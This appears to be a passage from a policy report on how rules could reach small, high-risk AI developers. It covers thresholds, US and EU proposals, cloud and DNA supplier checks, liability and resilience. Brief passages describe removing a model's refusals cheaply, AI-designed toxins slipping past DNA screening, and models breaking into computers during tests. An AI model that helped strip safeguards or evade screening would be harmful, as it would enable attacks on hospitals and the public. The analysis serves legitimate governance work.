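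Category 1 status would have made little difference in this case. Ofcom found illegal material on the forum, so the basic duties already applied, but it struggled to enforce them against a small foreign company. Category 1 status would have added tools for hiding suicide content, which are of little use to people who visit a site to find it. The campaigners' argument is stronger for sites whose material is harmful but legal, since the basic duties protecting adults cover only illegal content.

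*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from Ofcom's director of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. Much of Ofcom's early work had targeted small, risky services, the vast majority of them overseas. Some had registered in countries that reveal little about a company's owners, apparently to avoid enforcement.

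Sites may change their behaviour even when they don't pay their fines. Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September 2026 and reported that its site now had age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Another site, Fapello, briefly introduced checks, dropped them and then blocked UK visitors. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026) cites Ofcom's claim that all ten of the most popular pornography sites in the UK, and most of the top 100, now comply.

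Some users may have moved to sites that do not comply with the Act. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, says its traffic fell by 77% after the Act took effect, and that seven of the top ten search results for "free porn" in June 2026 led to sites breaking the rules. Aylo has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals benefit. The 77% figure may also exaggerate the fall, because VPN use in the UK has almost doubled and a visitor with a VPN can appear to be in another country. Still, a shift towards non-compliant sites is what Goodhart's boundary problem predicts.

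Griffiths asked the committee to consider letting courts order a site blocked for not paying a fine, or approve an order in advance that would take effect if a blocked site reopened. Another change would extend orders automatically to copies of a site at new addresses. All these changes would work through British internet companies, payment firms and search engines, which Ofcom can reach more easily than the owner of a forum abroad.

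### What carries over to AI?

AI rules would probably also push some activity to firms they don't cover, and a small amount of this displacement could do more damage than it did in banking. When British banking rules aimed to reduce lending, foreign branches offset a third of the intended reduction, but the other two-thirds still took place. With a dangerous AI model, the few users who move to an unregulated developer may be the people the rule was meant to stop, so a law could cover 99% of users and have almost no effect on attacks.

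AI regulators could also apply pressure through suppliers, because developers depend on cloud companies and on sites that host their models. The Archegos case suggests that suppliers will look after their own interests first. A cloud company that expects payment in advance has even less reason than a bank to worry about what its customer does, unless the law gives it one. The Griffiths letter also shows that a regulator may need the power to give suppliers orders before harm happens.

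Discretionary designation could reach a small lab that no automatic threshold covers. But the American council has designated no firms since 2014, and a court overturned one of its four designations. A power like this needs a clear standard, officials willing to use it and a procedure quick enough to act before the harm occurs. Speed matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer can publish one in an afternoon and nobody can recall the copies.

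The link between size and harm carries over much less well. A financial firm can pass on direct losses only to those who have lent to it or traded with it:

direct loss = amount owed × share not repaid

Forced sales can spread the damage further, but they also do more harm when the firm's positions are larger. LTCM and Archegos were small only by head count, and adding up their positions would have shown roughly how dangerous they were.

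For misuse of a published model, the calculation is different:

expected harm = n × p × h

Here n is the number of people who have a copy, p is the chance that any one of them uses it for a serious attack, and h is the average damage from an attack. Suppose 20,000 people download a model, each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, and an attack does $1 billion of damage:

20,000 × 0.000001 × $1 billion = $20 million

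The developer's revenue, staff and debts are not inputs, so the result is the same for a lab of ten people as for Google if the model and users are the same. Size still has some indirect influence, because a famous company's model will attract more downloads and a model trained with more compute is usually more capable. But even a model with few downloads could cause a disaster if one person misused it.

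Governments can also repair financial losses more easily than the harm from an epidemic or a stolen password. Emergency lending helped stop the runs on money-market funds in 2008 and 2020.

The financial comparison fits better for harm caused by a model's ordinary use. If an update makes a chatbot flatter users excessively, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025, the damage grows with the number of users. A threshold based on users would suit that risk, but would miss a small developer whose model helps one attacker.

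## What would bring small high-risk AI actors under the rules?

Different actors would need different rules. Removing revenue tests would subject low-revenue frontier labs to the full duties under American rules, and government testing could find dangerous models below the compute thresholds, at least when their weights are public. Someone who modifies a model anonymously will ignore most duties on developers. To limit what that person can do, governments have to rely on companies that supply computing power or synthetic DNA, and on making likely targets harder to attack.

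### Designating a model below the EU threshold

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act tells it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use
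- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- test results, including how independently the model can act and which tools it can use
- the model's reach, which the Commission presumes is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The Commission weighs these factors together, so a ten-person company could face the full systemic-risk duties because its model did well on tests. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. It could not fine providers until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well the power works.

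The legal standard may be a bigger obstacle than the procedure. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever the most advanced models improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, only matched a five-month-old leading model on short hacking tasks, and stronger models came out the same month. DeepSeek could argue that a model behind the leading ones does not qualify, even if its hacking ability is dangerous.

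Annex XIII counts registered users, but people who download open weights often do not register with anyone, so the Commission could find it hard to show that an open-weight model's impact is large enough to bring it under the rules. The annex's reference to biological sequences doesn't help cover specialised tools, because they are not general-purpose models.

Designation places no burden on harmless developers, but officials must spend time on each case, and it may end in court. It suits a handful of unusual models but would be a slow way to cover a whole class of developers.

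### Changing the definitions

California could cover a whole class of developers at once by changing the definitions in SB 53. The Department of Technology can propose new definitions of frontier models and developers in its yearly recommendations, which start in January 2027. It must consider federal and international thresholds and hear from companies, academics and open-source developers. It must also aim for simple tests that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

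That last aim favours compute and money as triggers, so the reviews are more likely to produce new values for the existing thresholds than a new kind of test. The department could propose dropping the revenue requirement, which would bring in low-revenue labs working at frontier scale, but the instruction to focus on well-resourced developers may discourage it from doing so.

The legislature would then have to pass a bill. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not change the law before January 2028. By then, if the current lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models would have caught up with the leading closed models of mid-2027.

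A regulator could move faster if it could change the thresholds itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and the official would have to consider advances in algorithms. But if better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would still have to ask Congress to lower the 10^26 threshold.

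### Duties that begin with a test result

A capability trigger would impose duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It could cover a cheap model as easily as an expensive one. Large developers already covered by the rules use such triggers, because California requires them to state the capability level at which they would consider a model a possible catastrophic risk. Using a capability trigger to decide which developers the rules cover is much harder.

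Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating their models. A simple calculation shows why. Let B be what a test is worth to the developer, for instance by helping it avoid a lawsuit. T is the cost of the test, q the chance that it finds a dangerous ability, and K the cost of the duties that would follow. The developer gains from testing only if:

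B > T + q × K

Suppose the benefit of testing (B) is $1 million and the cost (T) is $200,000. With no legal consequences, the developer should test. If testing has a 20% chance of triggering duties that cost $10 million, its expected cost rises to $2.2 million and the developer is better off not testing.

The law could require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, though some might test carelessly. It would also need a way to decide who must test, and the most obvious is a compute threshold, perhaps lower than today's. Alternatively, the law could presume that an untested model is dangerous if it scores above a certain level on public benchmarks. The developer would then have a reason to test, because a result showing that the model isn't dangerous would free the developer from duties.

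#### Testing by a public body

Testing by a public body deals with the incentive more directly, because the developer no longer decides whether its model is tested. For open-weight models, the tester does not need the developer's permission. The American and British government institutes have shown that this is practical by testing Z.ai's and Moonshot's models, but their findings currently create no duties for the developer.

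Testing closed models requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the White House issued an executive order in June 2026 asking for early access to AI models. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would test the models of every covered developer. The plan starts with compute and spending thresholds, but the regulator would eventually have to adopt a capability-based definition, with help from CAISI. ARI wants this definition to keep coverage on the frontier, so it might still leave out a dangerous model that was well behind the leading ones.

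Public testers could examine only a small fraction of models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release. At that pace, one team could assess about 16 models a year, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million. The June draft bill that FedScoop describes would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That could pay for many teams, but they would still have to choose which models to test. They could cover the strongest new open-weight releases and the most popular modified versions, but would probably miss an obscure model fine-tuned for one kind of attack.

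Even with a well-funded tester, someone would still have to decide which results count as dangerous. In biology, quick tests are also a poor guide to how much a model helps people in practice, but a regulator that waited for a laboratory trial of every model, like the eight-week one with novices, would usually act too late.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A rule triggered only by a finished model can't make a developer protect the weights from theft during training. This matters a great deal for a secretive frontier lab, but less for a company that plans to publish its weights, as long as the test happens before publication.

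### Light duties for many developers

Some duties are light enough to apply widely. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for registration, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer that wanted to offer an advanced model in a country would have to tell the government how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, how it had tested the model and what it knew about the risks. The information would be confidential, and the developer would not have to meet any safety standard.

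The proposed threshold was just above the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available, and about a fifth of California's threshold. Hadfield's reason for it was that governments know too little about new models to judge their risk. She did not claim that danger begins at that level, and she expected the threshold to change as officials learned more.

Hadfield would enforce registration through business customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before buying it, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A foreign developer would then need to register to sell to them. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and lawful businesses would have to stop using the model. Hadfield leaves open whether this should apply to a company that downloads an open-weight model for its own use.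 Unless it did, the scheme would miss much of the use of Chinese open-weight models. Even then, businesses could comply, but criminals would carry on using the models.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Incident reporting can cover small companies without anyone having to judge in advance which of them are dangerous. California already requires reports from every frontier developer, but it fines only the large ones for failing to send them. The state could extend the fines to smaller frontier developers, and a further amendment could cover incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

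The FRONTIER Act would widen the list of reportable incidents but keep the same compute threshold. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California counts this only if it kills or injures someone. The OpenAI break-ins during the Irregular tests would therefore be more likely to qualify, though the bill does not define loss of control. Irregular would still have no duty to report. A law could cover such operators by requiring anyone who runs an AI system to report when the system breaks into someone else's computers. This rule would place almost no burden on companies that have no incidents, but it would depend on operators noticing the break-ins.

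A whistleblower can reveal what a company has hidden from its regulator. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a section of the June draft that would forbid frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. In the EU, a general directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. But protecting reports of breaches does little at a developer that has no duty to assess dangerous capabilities. A better rule for small developers would protect reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a law. It would not help with a one-person developer, who has no colleagues to report the danger.

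### Whom would the federal proposals cover?

Proposals for a federal law in 2026 range from rules for a few giants to a licence for every AI company:

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Effect on smaller actors |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Senate draft, March | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Audits for political discrimination, which have little to do with catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Low-revenue labs escape the main duties |
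| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Every developer above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Low-revenue labs have basic duties |
| ARI's plan, August | Developers above 10^26 operations that spend $100 million a year on training | Covers rich labs with no sales |
| National AI Charter Act, outline, October | Every "AI company", a term it leaves undefined | Could cover almost all of them |

The Senate draft's requirements depend on how risky a system is, but the audits test for bias based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The June House draft followed California's revenue threshold and would have required audits by licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

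The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then split it into separate bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act took over the rules on catastrophic risk and replaced the revenue threshold with a test of both revenue and spending. A frontier developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The top tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

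These tests would classify some companies differently from California's. A frontier developer with steady annual sales of $300 million and annual AI spending of $600 million would be large under the bill, because it would have spent $1.8 billion over three years, but California would leave it in the lighter tier. Safe Superintelligence could not rise above the lowest tier under either, because it has no product to sell. Congress could change that by requiring companies to meet only one of the bill's two tests, or by dropping the revenue test, as ARI does.

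The lowest tier would do more than California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to describe its risk assessments when it released a model. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the option of renewal. Such an order could stop a lab from publishing dangerous weights if the government found out in time, but it would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

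According to Trahan's office, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. States could still regulate how people use AI. A federal law that set the compute threshold at 10^26 and stopped California from acting on risks below it could make the gap harder to close. That would depend on how courts read "frontier AI" in the final text.

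That clause may not survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain, since any bill still needs either a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

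Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has made the broadest proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in a government testing facility before release. The plan would cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Unless Congress defined "AI company" narrowly, the plan might also require the maker of a recipe chatbot to apply for a charter, appoint an independent safety officer and find a union representative for its board.

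### Checks by suppliers

Most developers and modifiers need something from a larger company. A government can require that company to check its customers, which is easier than finding every small actor.

#### Cloud companies

The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but it left office without finishing the rule. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a different rule, which was due to take effect on 19 November, to stop Chinese companies and some others from avoiding export controls by renting chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres anywhere that use restricted American chips, and the department expects them to check who owns their customers.

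A licence is necessary only above a certain amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives as equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a lot of chips for a small developer. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so a customer renting exactly 750 could do the same amount of work in:

2,100,000 ÷ 750 = 2,800 hours, or about 117 days

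Researchers raised a Qwen model's mathematics scores by fine-tuning it with only 16 of these chips for less than half an hour, so the rule is irrelevant to most people who modify models. It also screens customers by where their parent company is based, regardless of what they intend to do, so a dangerous project run by an American or British company would pass.

Its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

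A broader rule could require every cloud company to identify customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. This would cover frontier labs and many developers below the current thresholds. If the rule also covered rentals small enough for fine-tuning, it would include students and ordinary businesses, and cloud companies still couldn't tell a dangerous job from a harmless one without looking at customers' data.

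#### DNA suppliers

Making a computer-designed virus requires its genetic material, and most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening works whichever AI model produced the design, so it covers users of the specialised biological tools that AI laws leave out.

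Many leading suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act.

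When screening is voluntary, a customer can order from the least careful supplier. Customers can also split an order between companies, or make short pieces of DNA on a laboratory machine. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. Updates helped, but the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

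#### Model hosts

A law could require hosting sites to remove any model that a public body finds too dangerous to distribute. These sites currently have no general duty to test models. They could block exact copies of a removed model by checking each file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and people can share files directly. Such a law would make dangerous models harder for casual users to find but would do little to stop determined ones. It could also remove models that defenders need, so the public body should have technical staff and an appeals process.

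### Making developers pay for harm

Liability applies after an injury, so officials do not have to predict who will cause one. Small and large developers can both owe damages. The threat of damages may make companies take more care without registration, inspections or a compute threshold.

The threat weakens when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. If p is the chance of an accident, h the damage and W the company's assets, its expected cost is:

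expected cost = p × min(h, W)

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage to society is $1 million, but the start-up's own expected cost is only $2,000, because it can lose no more than its assets. Spending $50,000 to remove the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the start-up. A company as rich as Google does not have this problem with $1 billion of damage, because it could pay the full amount.

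Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap, as it does for drivers. An insurer that might have to pay $100 million would charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it, so the start-up would have a reason to spend the $50,000. However, insurers have little data on AI catastrophes, so early premiums would be guesses. A government would also need to know which developers exist before it could check that they had insurance.

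In the US, people harmed by AI mostly depend on ordinary state law, such as negligence. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so it should not affect most of these claims. The EU's revised product liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exempt a hobbyist who publishes a modified model. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove.

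### Preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread

Governments can also assume that some dangerous models will escape every rule, and try to limit the harm. For hacking, this means using the best available models to find security flaws, delivering fixes quickly and keeping backups that an attacker can't reach. For biology, it means detecting outbreaks early and being able to produce tests, protective equipment and vaccines at short notice.

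These measures work against all five kinds of actor because they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is. In the earlier formula for expected harm, n × p × h, rules for developers are meant to reduce n, the number of people with a dangerous model, or p, the chance that one of them succeeds. Good backups at a hospital reduce h, the damage from a successful attack. In the earlier example, halving h would cut the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, even if the model came from an unknown developer.

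The costs can be large, and they fall on hospitals, water companies and other targets, most of which had no part in creating the risk. The organisations most in need of help often have the fewest technical staff. A government can share the costs through grants, or require software companies to support their products for longer. FedScoop reports that the June draft would let the US cybersecurity agency award grants.

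Speed is the main difficulty. A hospital may have less than six months to install fixes before attackers get an open-weight model that can hack as well as today's leading models, and the Firefox attacks showed that even people who update promptly can be exposed. In biology, vaccine factories and monitoring networks take years to build, so a government has to start before it has seen the model that makes them necessary. If that model never comes, they would still help against natural epidemics.

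### Which designs cover which actors?

The table assumes that lawmakers adopt the stronger version of each design.

| Design | Low-revenue frontier lab | General-purpose developer below the line | Specialised developer | Modifier | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation and updating | Yes, if the revenue test goes | Yes, for a few strong models | No, without a new definition | Rarely | No |
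| Capability trigger | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, most easily with open weights | Only if the law covers specialised models | Yes, if testers find the model | Only if testers examine the whole system |
| Light duties | Yes | Yes, with a lower compute line | Only with a separate definition | Law-abiding companies | Incident reports, if the law names operators |
| Supplier checks | Cloud checks | Cloud checks for large runs | DNA screening | Removal by hosts | DNA screening, some cloud checks |
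| Liability | Up to its assets | Up to its assets | Up to its assets | Only if victims can identify it | Up to its assets |
| Resilience | Limits some harm | Limits harm from hacking and epidemics | Limits harm from epidemics | Works even if nobody can identify the modifier | Limits harm from hacking and epidemics |

Suppose someone using a false name downloads Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, spends $500 on removing its refusals and uploads the result. The original model is below every compute threshold for safety duties described so far. The European Commission could still designate the original model, which would require Moonshot to assess its risks. That might make Moonshot more careful with its next release, but it would not change the copies people already have.

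A public tester could download the modified version and show that it helps with cyberattacks. If the law allowed it, the tester could order the host to take the file down, and lawful businesses would stop using it. But the modifier could upload a slightly different version elsewhere the same evening. Registration would not help, because a modifier who hides their name will not register.

The cloud company that rented out the chips might know more. At the 2024 price of $1.80 per chip per hour, $500 buys about 280 chip-hours, or 16 chips for 17 hours. This is far too little to trigger the American rule, even if the customer is in China. If the company had checked the customer's identity anyway, the police could ask for it later. Victims could then sue, though a person who spends $500 on a model may not have much money to pay them. To sue Moonshot instead, they would have to persuade a court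 that it was responsible for a change someone else made, and then collect damages from a company in China.

If an attacker then used the model to design a pathogen, a DNA supplier might still refuse to sell the DNA needed to make it. An attack on a hospital's computers would not need a supplier. The hospital's ability to keep treating patients would depend mostly on how quickly it had installed software updates and whether the attacker could reach its backups.
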